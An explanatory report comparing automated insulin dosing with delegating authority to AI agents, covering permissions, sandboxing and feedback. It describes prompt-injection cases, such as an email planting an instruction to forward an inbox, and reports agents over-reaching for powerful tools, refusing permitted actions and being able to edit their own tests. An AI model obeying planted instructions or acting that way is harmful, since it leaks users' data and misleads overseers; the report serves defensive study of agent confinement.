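# What closed-loop drug delivery implies for delegating authority to AI agents

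## What is closed-loop drug delivery, and why compare it with AI agents?

In closed-loop drug delivery, a machine repeatedly measures something in a patient's body, works out how much of a drug to give, and gives it, without a person approving each dose. The system has three parts: a sensor, a control algorithm (the controller) and a pump. The best-established kind is automated insulin delivery, used mainly by people with type 1 diabetes, in which the sensor tracks glucose, the sugar in the blood. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) reports that US regulators approved the first commercial system in September 2016.

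In insulin dosing, software therefore has standing permission to do something that can kill a person, and researchers have published a good deal about how it got that permission. Companies and governments now face a related decision about how much AI agents may do before getting a person's approval. These agents are systems built on language models that carry out tasks through other software.

### One night of automated dosing

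Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose from the blood into muscle and fat and keeps the liver from releasing more. Beta cells in the pancreas normally make it, in amounts that rise and fall with every meal. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys those cells, and the person then depends on replacement insulin for life (Nwokolo and Hovorka, *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, 2023).

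Too much insulin and too little are both harmful, but over very different timescales. Too much makes blood glucose fall too low (hypoglycemia). The brain runs mostly on glucose, so confusion comes early, followed by seizures or coma and, in the worst cases, death within hours. Someone who is asleep may miss the early signs. Too little insulin leaves glucose high. If the body has almost none, it breaks down fat so fast that the blood turns acidic, usually within a day or so. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis, can also kill. A milder shortage that lasts for years damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and arteries. Insulin can't be removed once it is under the skin, so the remedy for an overdose is to eat sugar or have someone else inject a hormone that raises glucose.

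A woman with type 1 diabetes is asleep at three in the morning. She wears a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor with a filament under the skin, which estimates glucose in the fluid between her cells and transmits a reading every five to ten minutes, typically five. The latest reading is 165 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), up from 158 five minutes ago, and her target is 110. The controller, which runs on the pump or on a phone, uses the new reading to compute how much insulin to give over the next few minutes, allowing for insulin on board (insulin the pump has already delivered that has not yet acted). The pump then delivers that amount under her skin. Five minutes later a new reading arrives, which partly reflects the earlier doses, and the controller repeats the calculation. This cycle runs 96 times in eight hours of sleep without her approving any of the doses.

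Nwokolo and Hovorka describe three main classes of control algorithm. The simplest to write down is the proportional-integral-derivative controller, which in its textbook form sets the insulin rate $u$ from the gap $e$ between measured glucose and target:

$$u = K_P\,e + K_I \int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term depends on how far she is from target now (55 mg/dL), the second on how far and how long she has been away from it, and the third on how fast the gap is changing (1.4 mg/dL per minute). The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set how strongly each term affects the amount of insulin delivered. In model predictive control, the software uses a mathematical model to predict her glucose and picks the insulin delivery that keeps the predicted curve closest to target over a set period. It can also update the model as data come in, for instance when her sensitivity to insulin changes.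 The remaining class, fuzzy logic, sets the amount of insulin using approximate rules drawn from the practice of diabetes clinicians.

Insulin is one member of a larger family. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, and the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines the family as devices that automatically adjust or maintain a physiologic variable, by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor on the patient. The guidance gives several examples besides insulin:

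- anesthesia machines that adjust the anesthetic according to exhaled gas or brain activity
- ventilators that change the oxygen supply according to the oxygen level in the blood
- systems that raise or lower the flow of fluids or blood-pressure drugs as the patient's pressure moves
- devices that warm or cool a patient, which deliver no drug at all

Nothing in the definition requires machine learning, or anything that most people would now call AI.

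### From a fixed rate to a closed loop

The simplest way to automate drug delivery is a fixed infusion, in which a pump delivers a drug at a programmed rate until someone changes it. Engineers call this open-loop because it uses no feedback. Closed-loop devices still use it as a fallback mode, the predefined safe behavior a device switches to when it detects a fault. For example, the FDA guidance describes a device that alerts the user and continues at a preset level if a sensor comes loose.

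Automated insulin delivery moved away from the fixed rate in steps. Early systems could only stop the pump, first when glucose fell below a threshold and later when an algorithm predicted that it would. Nwokolo and Hovorka point out that this reduced hypoglycemia but did nothing about high glucose. Software was probably allowed to withhold insulin before it was allowed to add any because wrongly withholding insulin usually leaves more time to notice the error.

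The next step was the hybrid closed loop, which adjusts insulin delivery by itself between meals and overnight but relies on the user to announce meals, mostly because of timing. Insulin delivered under the skin absorbs slowly, and a plate of pasta can raise glucose faster than a dose can lower it if the dose starts only when glucose begins to rise. The woman in the example knows at seven in the evening that she is about to eat, but her sensor will detect the rise in glucose only later. So in most systems she estimates the carbohydrate in the meal, enters it, and starts the extra dose before eating.

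A fully closed loop would not need the user to announce meals, but writers disagree about what else the term requires. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, found that some use it for any system that needs no meal announcements, while others reserve it for systems with no human involvement in operation or oversight. They prefer to describe stages in which the user stops managing low glucose first, then high glucose, then meals, then exercise and illness. The user still handles equipment failure at nearly every stage, and may occasionally have to even at the last. In October, Isaacs (2026) reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* on a new roadmap whose first author works at the diabetes research organization Breakthrough T1D. The roadmap defines a fully closed loop as one that does not require users to announce meals or activity, and this report uses the term in that sense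 from here on.

In January 2026, Lal and colleagues could find no manufacturer with regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements. The only people dosing that way in everyday life were using open-source systems built by patients and their families. Regulators have therefore granted wide authority overnight but much less at mealtimes, and anyone who cites insulin delivery as a precedent for full autonomy is citing a use that regulators had not yet approved.

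### What an agent is, and what it may do

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. These tools let the language model do more than produce text, such as run a command, open a web page or send an email. Given a bug report, a coding agent might read the relevant files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. By that definition, an insulin controller with its monitor and pump is also an agent.

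A system's capability is distinct from its delegated authority, which is its permission to act without prior human approval of each action. A full insulin pump typically holds enough insulin for two or three days, but no controller has permission to deliver it all at once, which could kill the wearer. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and they treat it as a choice that developers make, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. Their scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user, and they propose that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum level.

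| Level | User's role | What the user does | Systems placed there, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks, and can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | Replit Agent and GitHub Copilot Agent, both for coding |
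| 4 | Approver | Steps in for blockers and consequential actions | Devin and SWE Agent, both for coding |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, which automates research |

Coding agents sat at Level 3 or 4 in mid-2025. The scale does not cover medical devices, and an insulin controller fits it awkwardly. Overnight the wearer is close to an observer, though she can change settings or give herself extra insulin as well as switch the system off. When the sensor fails and an alarm wakes her, she is an approver dealing with a blocker. At meals she supplies information the system lacks and usually starts the dose as well, which looks like Level 3 or even Level 2. The controller probably belongs around Level 4 for background insulin and a level or two lower for food.

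The insulin controller and the coding agent are close together on this scale because it measures only how little the user is involved. Feng and colleagues use a separate term, agency, for the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends partly on the tools available. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy and low agency if it runs all day without supervision. An insulin controller is much like that agent, while a coding agent with a command line and an internet connection can have plenty of both. Much of the difficulty in applying the medical precedent to AI agents comes from their agency, which a rule about when to ask for approval does not reduce.

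### How large the precedent is, and what it would have to show

Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical studies, for trials involving AI and had found 8,532 by the end of April 2026. Language models did most of the sorting from the registry text, so the totals are approximate. Only 184 trials, about 2 percent, involved systems at the top of a four-level autonomy scale, where a system can change treatment without a person having to review each decision. About seven in ten of these were for glucose control (the paper gives 125 in its results and "approximately 130" in its discussion). Ten more involved anesthesia or sedation. The others included oxygen and ventilation, blood-pressure drugs, and a few applications that do not involve dosing, such as brain stimulation after a stroke.

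Rokach attributes the clustering to these fields having a stable signal from the body that can serve as continuous feedback. That is plausible, but the count can't establish it, because glucose control also had three decades of control engineering behind it and an established route through the FDA, as Rokach notes. Either could have drawn trials to the field. At least one registered study goes further and uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns how to dose from the results of its own actions, to control a sedative during surgery. Experienced anesthesiologists dose the comparison group.

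Five conditions accompanied the delegation of insulin dosing. They recur across the FDA guidance and the trial record, although the guidance does not present them as a set.

- The action space, meaning everything the system is able and permitted to do at each step, is narrow: the controller sets the delivery of one drug.
- Feedback is continuous, with a new glucose reading every few minutes.
- The outcome is measurable, most often as time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.
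- Hard limits bound the dose from outside the decision-making algorithm, which cannot change them.
- Trials came in stages, from closely supervised studies of a night or a day in research facilities to six months or more of ordinary life at home.

These lessons apply to AI agents only if conditions such as dose limits and staged trials are the reason the delegation worked. Another possible explanation is that the alternative was poor. *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults* reports that most people with type 1 diabetes miss the recommended glucose targets, so a controller had to improve on tired people doing arithmetic several times a day, for life. An agent that replaces a competent accountant has to meet a higher standard. A third explanation is that the person who bears the risk wears the device, often feels its errors, and can take it off. If the poor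 alternative and the wearer's control are the main reasons it worked, building dose limits and staged trials into an agent would copy the wrong part of the arrangement.

The conditions also have to be achievable in the new case, with trade-offs that someone would accept. Insulin dosing was a narrow, repetitive, numerical task long before anyone automated it, whereas people want general-purpose agents largely for their breadth. Diabetes care itself gives some reason for caution. In *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes*, Maaz, Maaz and colleagues (2026) want automated delivery to be the default for type 1 diabetes. But for type 2 diabetes, which is more common and often comes with other illnesses, they support automating only defined and validated tasks, such as adjusting insulin or screening for eye disease. A doctor would still choose among other drugs and make any decision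 that depends on a patient's frailty or social circumstances.

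## How little is a dosing controller allowed to do, and can an agent be confined in the same way?

An insulin controller's whole output in each cycle is a single number, the dose, because the drug and the route are fixed. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) describes the six approved systems then in clinical use, and all of them pump insulin under the skin.

People settle almost everything else. A doctor has already diagnosed diabetes and prescribed insulin. The wearer or her clinic chooses the glucose target within the manufacturer's fixed range. On CamAPS FX, the default is 104 mg/dL and the wearer can pick anything from 80 to 200. The wearer also announces meals. Each system may dose only certain people. As of April 2025, Diabeloop's DBLG1 was approved only for adults, Medtronic's 780G for people aged 7 and over, and the iLet for people aged 6 and over.

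The FDA recommends that manufacturers state these boundaries when they submit a device. They should describe the intended patients, including their other illnesses, and the people who should not use the device. They should list the range and step size of every setting a user can change, and explain how the device stays within the drug's labeling. They should also disclose whether the device picks its own treatment target, which implies that a device may do so.

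These limits don't depend on how capable the controller is. Some of the six systems learn from the wearer's past days and others don't, but in all of them the only instruction the pump accepts is a quantity of insulin. That would still be true if an engineer replaced the algorithm with the most capable model in the world.

### Why the order of the choices matters more than their number

Suppose a pump can give between 0 and 1 unit of insulin in each five-minute cycle, in steps of 0.05. The controller has 21 choices. Now take an agent that picks one of 20 tools and writes a text argument for it, such as the body of an email. If the text is 100 words long and comes from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the agent has

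$$20 \times 10{,}000^{100} = 2 \times 10^{401}$$

possible actions. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody can list the ones that aren't.

Having only 21 options per cycle does not by itself make the controller safe. A night has 96 cycles, so there are $21^{96}$, or about $10^{127}$, possible sequences of choices, too many for anyone to have tested them all.

Engineers can manage without testing them all because the choices come in an order. Other things equal, more insulin means lower glucose. If one night's doses $u_t$ are never larger than another night's doses $v_t$, then glucose on the first night stays at or above glucose on the second:

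$$u_t \le v_t \ \text{for every cycle } t \;\Rightarrow\; G_u(t) \ge G_v(t) \ \text{for every } t$$

So the risk of low glucose is greatest on a night when the controller gives a full unit in every cycle, and the risk of high glucose is greatest when it gives no insulin at all. Every other night falls between these two. A full unit in every cycle adds up to 96 units, well over what most adults with type 1 diabetes use in a whole day. An engineer can simulate that night and then cap the dose to rule it out. More insulin always pushes glucose lower, but how far it falls depends on the person and on exercise and illness.

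An agent's actions have no such order. Deleting a file isn't more or less of the same thing as issuing a refund. Even permissions, which are much tidier than actions, often can't be ranked. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables to look for the smallest set of permissions sufficient for each of thousands of tasks. About 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace data, had two or more minimal sets, none contained in another, so there was no single smallest set. On Google's services the figure was 3.2 percent for comparable tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates may differ for agents' real work.

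One of Xu's examples is an agent that needs to read basic project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One permission covers 286 operations across 10 services and lets the agent change data. Another is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. The read-only permission is the better choice if the main concern is damage, but the first is probably better if the concern is leaks. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) makes the general point that authority "is not a scalar dial", although an insulin controller's authority very nearly is.

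### How software narrows an agent's choices

For decades, programmers have confined software mostly by least privilege, the principle that each program gets only the permissions its job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this is hard for agents. An ordinary program has a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. A language model "represents all possible programs at once", and the person who gives it a task may know nothing about security.

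The crudest way to confine an agent is to list the tools it may use. An agent that summarizes email gets a tool for reading messages and none for sending them. When Utah let a language-model system renew prescriptions, it similarly limited the system to a list of permitted drugs. A tool list is easy to check, but it controls only which tools the agent uses. If the job is to send one message to Alice, the list has to allow sending email, and then the agent can send anything to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at several further levels: whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments the tool receives, how much data comes back, and how much authority an agent gives its helpers.

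A task-specific permission policy covers the arguments as well. In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The mechanism works like this:

1. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request. It allows one action, which is searching for that particular email.
2. The to-do list calls for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes new rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack.
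3. A separate program compares the old and new policies as logical formulas. The new one allows more, so it needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes a rule that allows messages to that name only. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains an instruction, planted by an outsider, to forward the whole inbox. No rule allows sending email, so the attempt fails.

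This cut the success rate of planted instructions from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another benchmark. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. A real user might not have to approve much, since only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. A simpler defense, in which a model picked a list of tools before each task, let through more attacks and blocked more legitimate work.

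It matters that a separate program enforces the policy. *SudoBench* (2026) tested models that were only told what they were authorized to do. When they could see where each request came from, they passed 91.2 percent of the cases that called for a refusal but only 58.0 percent of those that called for action. Giving them fuller information about permissions lowered the second figure to 53.8 percent. Some models refused because the data looked sensitive, without checking whether they had permission to use it.

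Agents that choose their own tools can also err toward too much privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to retry the weaker tool before using a stronger one. That seems worth doing, but it leaves the restraint inside the model, whereas an insulin pump can't deliver a second drug whatever its controller does.

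The method closest to the insulin case replaces free text with typed values, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent into two models. One reads untrusted material but can't take actions, and it passes typed values to the other, which can. For a shopping agent, the first model turns each product review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how favorable the review is and one for how relevant. However long the review is, the second model receives one of only 121 possible pairs, much as a sleeping woman's insulin controller receives mainly a glucose value from her body. A dishonest reviewer can still raise a score but can't pass a command to the model that acts.

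| Agent | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, typed values | Attacks succeeding, free text | Attacks succeeding, typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents performed as well as before, because the information they needed, such as which meeting times suit the other person, fit into numbers and fixed choices. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, because much of the useful information in a bug report is in the explanation, which doesn't fit that format.

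### What a single general tool does to the boundary

The bug-fixing agent also shows that an agent with few tools can still do a lot. Its only action is to run a command in a shell, the text interface to a computer's operating system. That lets it read, edit or delete any file the system allows, and write and run new programs. Jacob and colleagues restrict the information that reaches this agent but not the commands it can run.

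A browser is just as general, since it allows any action a website offers. A policy can restrict whom an agent emails, but limiting the message body to a few fixed choices would defeat the purpose of most email.

For a shell, the best remedy is probably an isolated environment, in which the operating system enforces the limits whatever command the agent runs. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how such limits affect coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy modeled on corporate security rules. Under the policy, the agents could reach only approved network addresses, could write only to a small part of the file system, and had no administrator rights. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so the agents discovered them when a command failed.

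All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, 18.3 percentage points, while its costs rose 21 percent. Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points, but its costs rose 167 percent. With three attempts per task, these figures are better for showing how widely the models varied than for ranking them.

Davidovich and colleagues showed that seven of the 89 tasks required something the strict policy forbade and that the other 82 were still solvable. The unavoidable part of any agent's loss is therefore at most 7.9 percentage points. About half or more of Sonnet 5's drop came from tasks it could still have done, and better agents might recover that part. The experiment measured how much performance the agents lost under confinement and didn't try to measure the harm that confinement prevents.

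Isolation is weaker against leaks, because a permitted channel can carry forbidden data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an isolated environment that allows outgoing email. An agent influenced by an attacker can still put confidential data into a plausible email.

### How permitted actions combine

Insulin doses that are harmless individually can also add up to a harmful one. Someone who takes several corrections within an hour because her glucose hasn't come down yet can end up dangerously low. But doses combine by addition, so the controller can track them with one running estimate of the insulin still active, called insulin on board. Interactions are harder to manage when two closed loops treat the same patient. If one device adjusts a blood-pressure drug while another adjusts an anesthetic, which can itself lower blood pressure, each disturbs the variable the other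 depends on. The FDA recommends that manufacturers characterize such interactions. With two loops there is only one pair to study, but an agent with twenty tools has 190 pairs and about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten calls, even ignoring the arguments passed to each tool.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives by reading a salary spreadsheet, fetching industry figures from the web, summarizing both and emailing the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, but together the steps send confidential salary information outside the company. This leak requires no attacker, as *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) also stresses.

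Their remedy attaches a budget to every piece of data, meaning the set of places it may still go. When a tool $t$ combines inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ into an output $y$, the output's budget is whatever all the inputs and the tool have in common:

$$B(y) = \mathrm{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_k)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pass}(t)$ is the broadest set of permissions the tool allows for its output. If the company allows salaries only on an internal screen, and web figures both on screen and in email, the summary may appear only on screen. Data can lose permissions as it moves from tool to tool but can't regain them. The permissions carry the relevant history forward in a form that software can check, roughly as insulin on board does for doses.

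Jiang and colleagues tested the system with five models on 82 tasks they designed to provoke this kind of failure. Attacks succeeded 25 to 68 percent of the time without the system and 0 to 4.8 percent with it, and the agents still completed 96 to 100 percent of the legitimate tasks. Many of the remaining failures involved a shell, where an agent could write a script to run later or pass data between commands without the system detecting it.

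The protection also depended heavily on who described each tool and data source. With expert descriptions, the system blocked every attack in one test and allowed all legitimate tasks. With naive descriptions, it blocked 27.3 percent of attacks and allowed only half of the legitimate tasks.

CaMeL, an earlier system, also tracks where data came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Davidovich and colleagues, however, cite a drop of several points in task success and 2.8 times as much text for the models to process.

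Another approach is to forbid dangerous pairs of permissions. *AGENTCAP* (2026) includes rules that stop an agent from holding both permissions in such a pair, perhaps access to payroll and the ability to email outsiders. These rules catch only the pairs that someone thought of, and they may miss combinations spread over several agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve another's access. Parisel cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed that it is generally difficult to decide whether a user or program could ever acquire a given permission, unless designers restrict the permission system.

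### Whether a confined agent is still worth having

An obvious objection to such confinement is that people want agents that can handle whatever comes up. Without a shell, a browser or free text, an agent may be an ordinary program with a language model inside.

Confining an agent this way seems to be good enough for many jobs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed or pilot systems. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a structured workflow with a limited set of actions, and 68 percent of the surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One agent prepares and obtains insurance approvals for clinicians, tedious work with a fairly fixed sequence. Of the developers who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work,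 83 percent preferred the agent.

These were mostly working deployments that the researchers reached through professional networks, so failed projects are probably underrepresented. The data end in November 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, and some of the teams may have loosened their limits. But the teams had deliberately chosen narrow designs, trading capability for reliability, and people still used their products.

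*Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) draws on management practice to recommend similar limits. Agents should get tasks that are bounded, observable and reversible, with objective checks on the result, and no more authority than each task needs. This advice about which jobs to delegate fits the measurements above. Confinement reduces an agent's usefulness only a little where the job was already narrow, but considerably in open-ended work such as fixing software, where people are keenest to use agents.

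A general-purpose agent can still work inside a narrow boundary if the boundary changes with each task, as it does in *Progent*. I think this is the most promising answer to the objection, but the difficulty then becomes setting the right boundary for each task.

The manufacturer of an insulin system sets the system's boundary once, and the FDA reviews it before anyone wears the device. A language model may set a new boundary for an agent in seconds, many times a day. The low attack rates on AgentDojo suggest that models can do this well when the tools are clearly defined. But *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models were asked to work out the permissions for a chain of steps, and they left out some that were necessary and granted others that were unused or sensitive.

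Developers can check afterward whether an agent needed each permission it requested. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for a coding agent by running the same task twice from the same starting point, once with every requested permission and once with one removed. If the finished code passes the same tests both times, the agent didn't need that permission for that task. The method requires an extra run for each permission and tests that show whether the code is correct.

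## What tells a controller that it is wrong, and what would tell an agent?

An insulin controller gets the dose slightly wrong in almost every cycle. It relies on an estimate of how strongly insulin acts on the wearer, and a cold or a run before dinner can make that estimate wrong. Usually this does no harm, because the error shows up in later glucose readings and the controller adjusts the next doses to compensate.

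### How later doses correct earlier ones

The woman from the earlier example is asleep at 165 mg/dL, with a target of 110. Suppose her controller calculates doses as if one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, but tonight a unit lowers it by only 40. To close the gap of 55, the controller gives 1.1 units on top of her background insulin, and her glucose falls by 44, to 121. It then gives another 0.22 units for the remaining gap of 11, which brings her to about 112, within 3 mg/dL of her target, even though its figure for her insulin sensitivity is still wrong.

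In general, if a unit really lowers glucose by $s$ and the controller assumes $\hat{s}$, the gap left after $n$ corrections is

$$e_n = e_0\left(1 - \frac{s}{\hat{s}}\right)^n$$

The gap shrinks with each correction as long as $s$ is less than twice $\hat{s}$, so feedback will bring her to target even if the estimate is far off. If $s$ is more than twice $\hat{s}$, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix, so the gap grows.

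The formula also assumes that each dose finishes acting before the next one, but insulin acts for hours. A rapid-acting type starts to work after 10 to 20 minutes, has its greatest effect after an hour or two, and is still partly active at four hours. The sensor adds a further delay because it measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which typically lags the blood by five to ten minutes. The reading at 3:05 therefore contains almost no information about the dose the pump gave at 3:00.

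A controller that ignored this delay would be dangerous. It would give 1.1 units at three o'clock, measure no change in her glucose five minutes later and give another 1.1 units. By 3:25, after six doses, she would have received 6.6 units, enough to lower her glucose by 264 mg/dL when it is only 165 mg/dL. Real controllers avoid this by subtracting the insulin on board when they compute each dose.

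If the controller gives too much insulin, it can only stop giving more, because the insulin already under the skin keeps seeping into the bloodstream for hours. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding a second hormone, such as glucagon, that raises glucose, but the gain so far is small. Nwokolo and Hovorka cite a pooled analysis of 17 trials in which two-hormone systems reduced the time people spent below 70 mg/dL by 1.2 percentage points compared with insulin alone. Time in range didn't improve significantly, and the second hormone caused more stomach and bowel symptoms.

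### When the sensor is wrong

All of this depends on an accurate reading, and the sensor often measures something other than what the doctor cares about. The FDA distinguishes the controlled variable, which the device is supposed to maintain, from the feedback variable, which the sensor measures. Its example is a machine that adjusts oxygen for newborns. The controlled variable is the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but measuring that continuously may not be possible, so the machine uses a pulse oximeter, which estimates saturation through the skin.

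The FDA recommends that manufacturers measure how closely the feedback variable agrees with the controlled variable across the intended patients, and identify where the two disagree. Pulse oximeters, for instance, can be less accurate at low saturations, when a baby most needs an accurate reading. In automated anesthesia, the controlled variable is how deeply unconscious the patient is, and the feedback variable comes from electrical activity in the brain. Other drugs can distort that signal, and so can the electrical tool a surgeon uses to seal blood vessels. The guidance also warns that a sensor accurate enough to use on its own may not be accurate enough for a closed loop. A nurse who sees an odd number can check it before acting, while a controller normally acts on it within minutes.

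For insulin, the controlled variable is blood glucose, and the feedback variable is a sensor's estimate of it from the fluid under the skin. Feedback corrects errors in the dose, but errors in the sensor carry over to the patient's real glucose. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low, the controller holds back insulin until the reading settles at 110, and the patient's real glucose settles at 170. If the sensor reads 60 too high, real glucose settles at 50, low enough to cause confusion. In both cases, the controller's data would show glucose on target at 110.

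False glucose readings led to a recall in November 2025, when Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. The company traced the fault to one of several production lines. That line had made about 3 million of the sensors sold in the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half of them had already expired or been used. By then it had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault. Of these, 57 events and no deaths occurred in the United States. By January 7, 2026, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, reports had risen to 860 serious injuries, with deaths still at seven. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

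The notices mainly describe the danger of people acting on a false low reading, such as by skipping insulin or eating sugar they don't need. They don't separate people who used automated delivery from people who dosed themselves, so the figures can't show how closed-loop systems performed. But a controller receiving the same readings would also have given too little insulin, and overnight nobody would have been awake to question them.

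Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* explains that the company learned of the sensor fault from users who reported incorrect low readings. They presumably noticed because they felt fine or because a finger-prick test gave a higher reading. Abbott advised customers to use a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor reading didn't match their symptoms. Symptoms and finger-prick tests don't depend on the sensor, and a controller that relies on one sensor has access to neither.

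A year earlier, Abbott had recalled other Libre 3 sensors for the opposite fault. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) reports that a small number gave falsely high readings, which can lead to an insulin overdose. At the time, Abbott had reports of two injuries and no deaths. A missing signal is easier to deal with than a false one, because the controller can detect that it is missing and switch to its fallback mode.

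### What an agent has in place of a sensor

An AI agent usually has several partial signals rather than a single sensor. They arrive at different times and cover different parts of the work.

| Signal | Delay | What it covers | Independence from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Seconds to hours | Whatever someone wrote a test for | High if the agent can't edit the tests, otherwise low |
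| Error messages | Immediate | Actions that fail; a harmful action that works produces none | High, though the agent chooses how to respond |
| Logs | Recorded at once, often read much later or never | Most of what the agent does through its tools, but few of the effects | High if a separate system keeps them |
| User complaints | Hours to months | Harm that someone notices and connects to the agent | High |
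| The agent's own account | Immediate | Potentially everything, including its reasons | None |

A glucose monitor gives good coverage of the one variable that matters, with little delay, and the controller cannot tamper with its readings. Each of the agent's signals lacks at least one of these three properties. Test results probably come closest, and coding agents benefit from them more than most agents do. An agent that negotiates with a supplier may get no usable signal until the goods arrive.

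The FDA's distinction between controlled and feedback variables carries over quite well to agents. When an agent fixes a bug, the controlled variable is whether the software now works for the people who use it, and the feedback variable is whether the tests pass. A sensor manufacturer can compare sensor readings with volunteers' blood samples before selling anything, and the result will hold roughly for later wearers. For a general-purpose agent, the relationship between the two variables changes with every job. Tests that are a good measure of whether one bug is fixed may not cover the next bug at all.

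Agents have one advantage over insulin pumps because much of their work can be undone. Version-control systems store earlier versions of code, so an agent's bad edit can be completely reversed. An unsent draft is just as easy to delete. But once an agent has sent an email or made a payment, it usually can't undo the action, much as a pump can't remove insulin it has delivered.

### How errors add up over a long task

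Undoing mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, has no way to recover from an error, and needs 100 steps to finish. Its chance of finishing without an error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that is almost always right therefore fails on nearly two jobs in three. Now suppose that a check follows each step, and that for a share $d$ of the errors, the check catches the mistake and the agent can undo it and try again. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the chance of finishing $n$ steps with no lasting error becomes

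$$P = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon d}\right)^n$$

For 100 steps at a 1 percent error rate, this gives:

| Share of errors caught and undone | Chance of no lasting error |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

The agent is no more accurate in the last row than in the first. An error that the check catches but nobody can undo counts the same as an error the check misses. A perfect check on an agent that sends emails may therefore be less useful than a mediocre check on an agent that writes drafts.

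Delayed checking also adds work, even when every step is reversible and the check is perfect. If the check runs after each step, the agent needs an average of 101 steps to complete the 100-step task. If it runs after every tenth step and the agent has to repeat all ten whenever it finds an error, the average is 111. If it runs only at the end, the agent has to start over whenever it finds an error, and the average is 273.

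These figures treat errors as independent, but real errors tend to cluster in hard jobs. An agent with the same average error rate would therefore probably finish more than 37 percent of its jobs without error and make many errors in the rest. Clustering also weakens the check if the checker is another copy of the same model. That copy will tend to miss the errors the first one made, and $d$ will be lowest on the hard jobs, where most errors occur.

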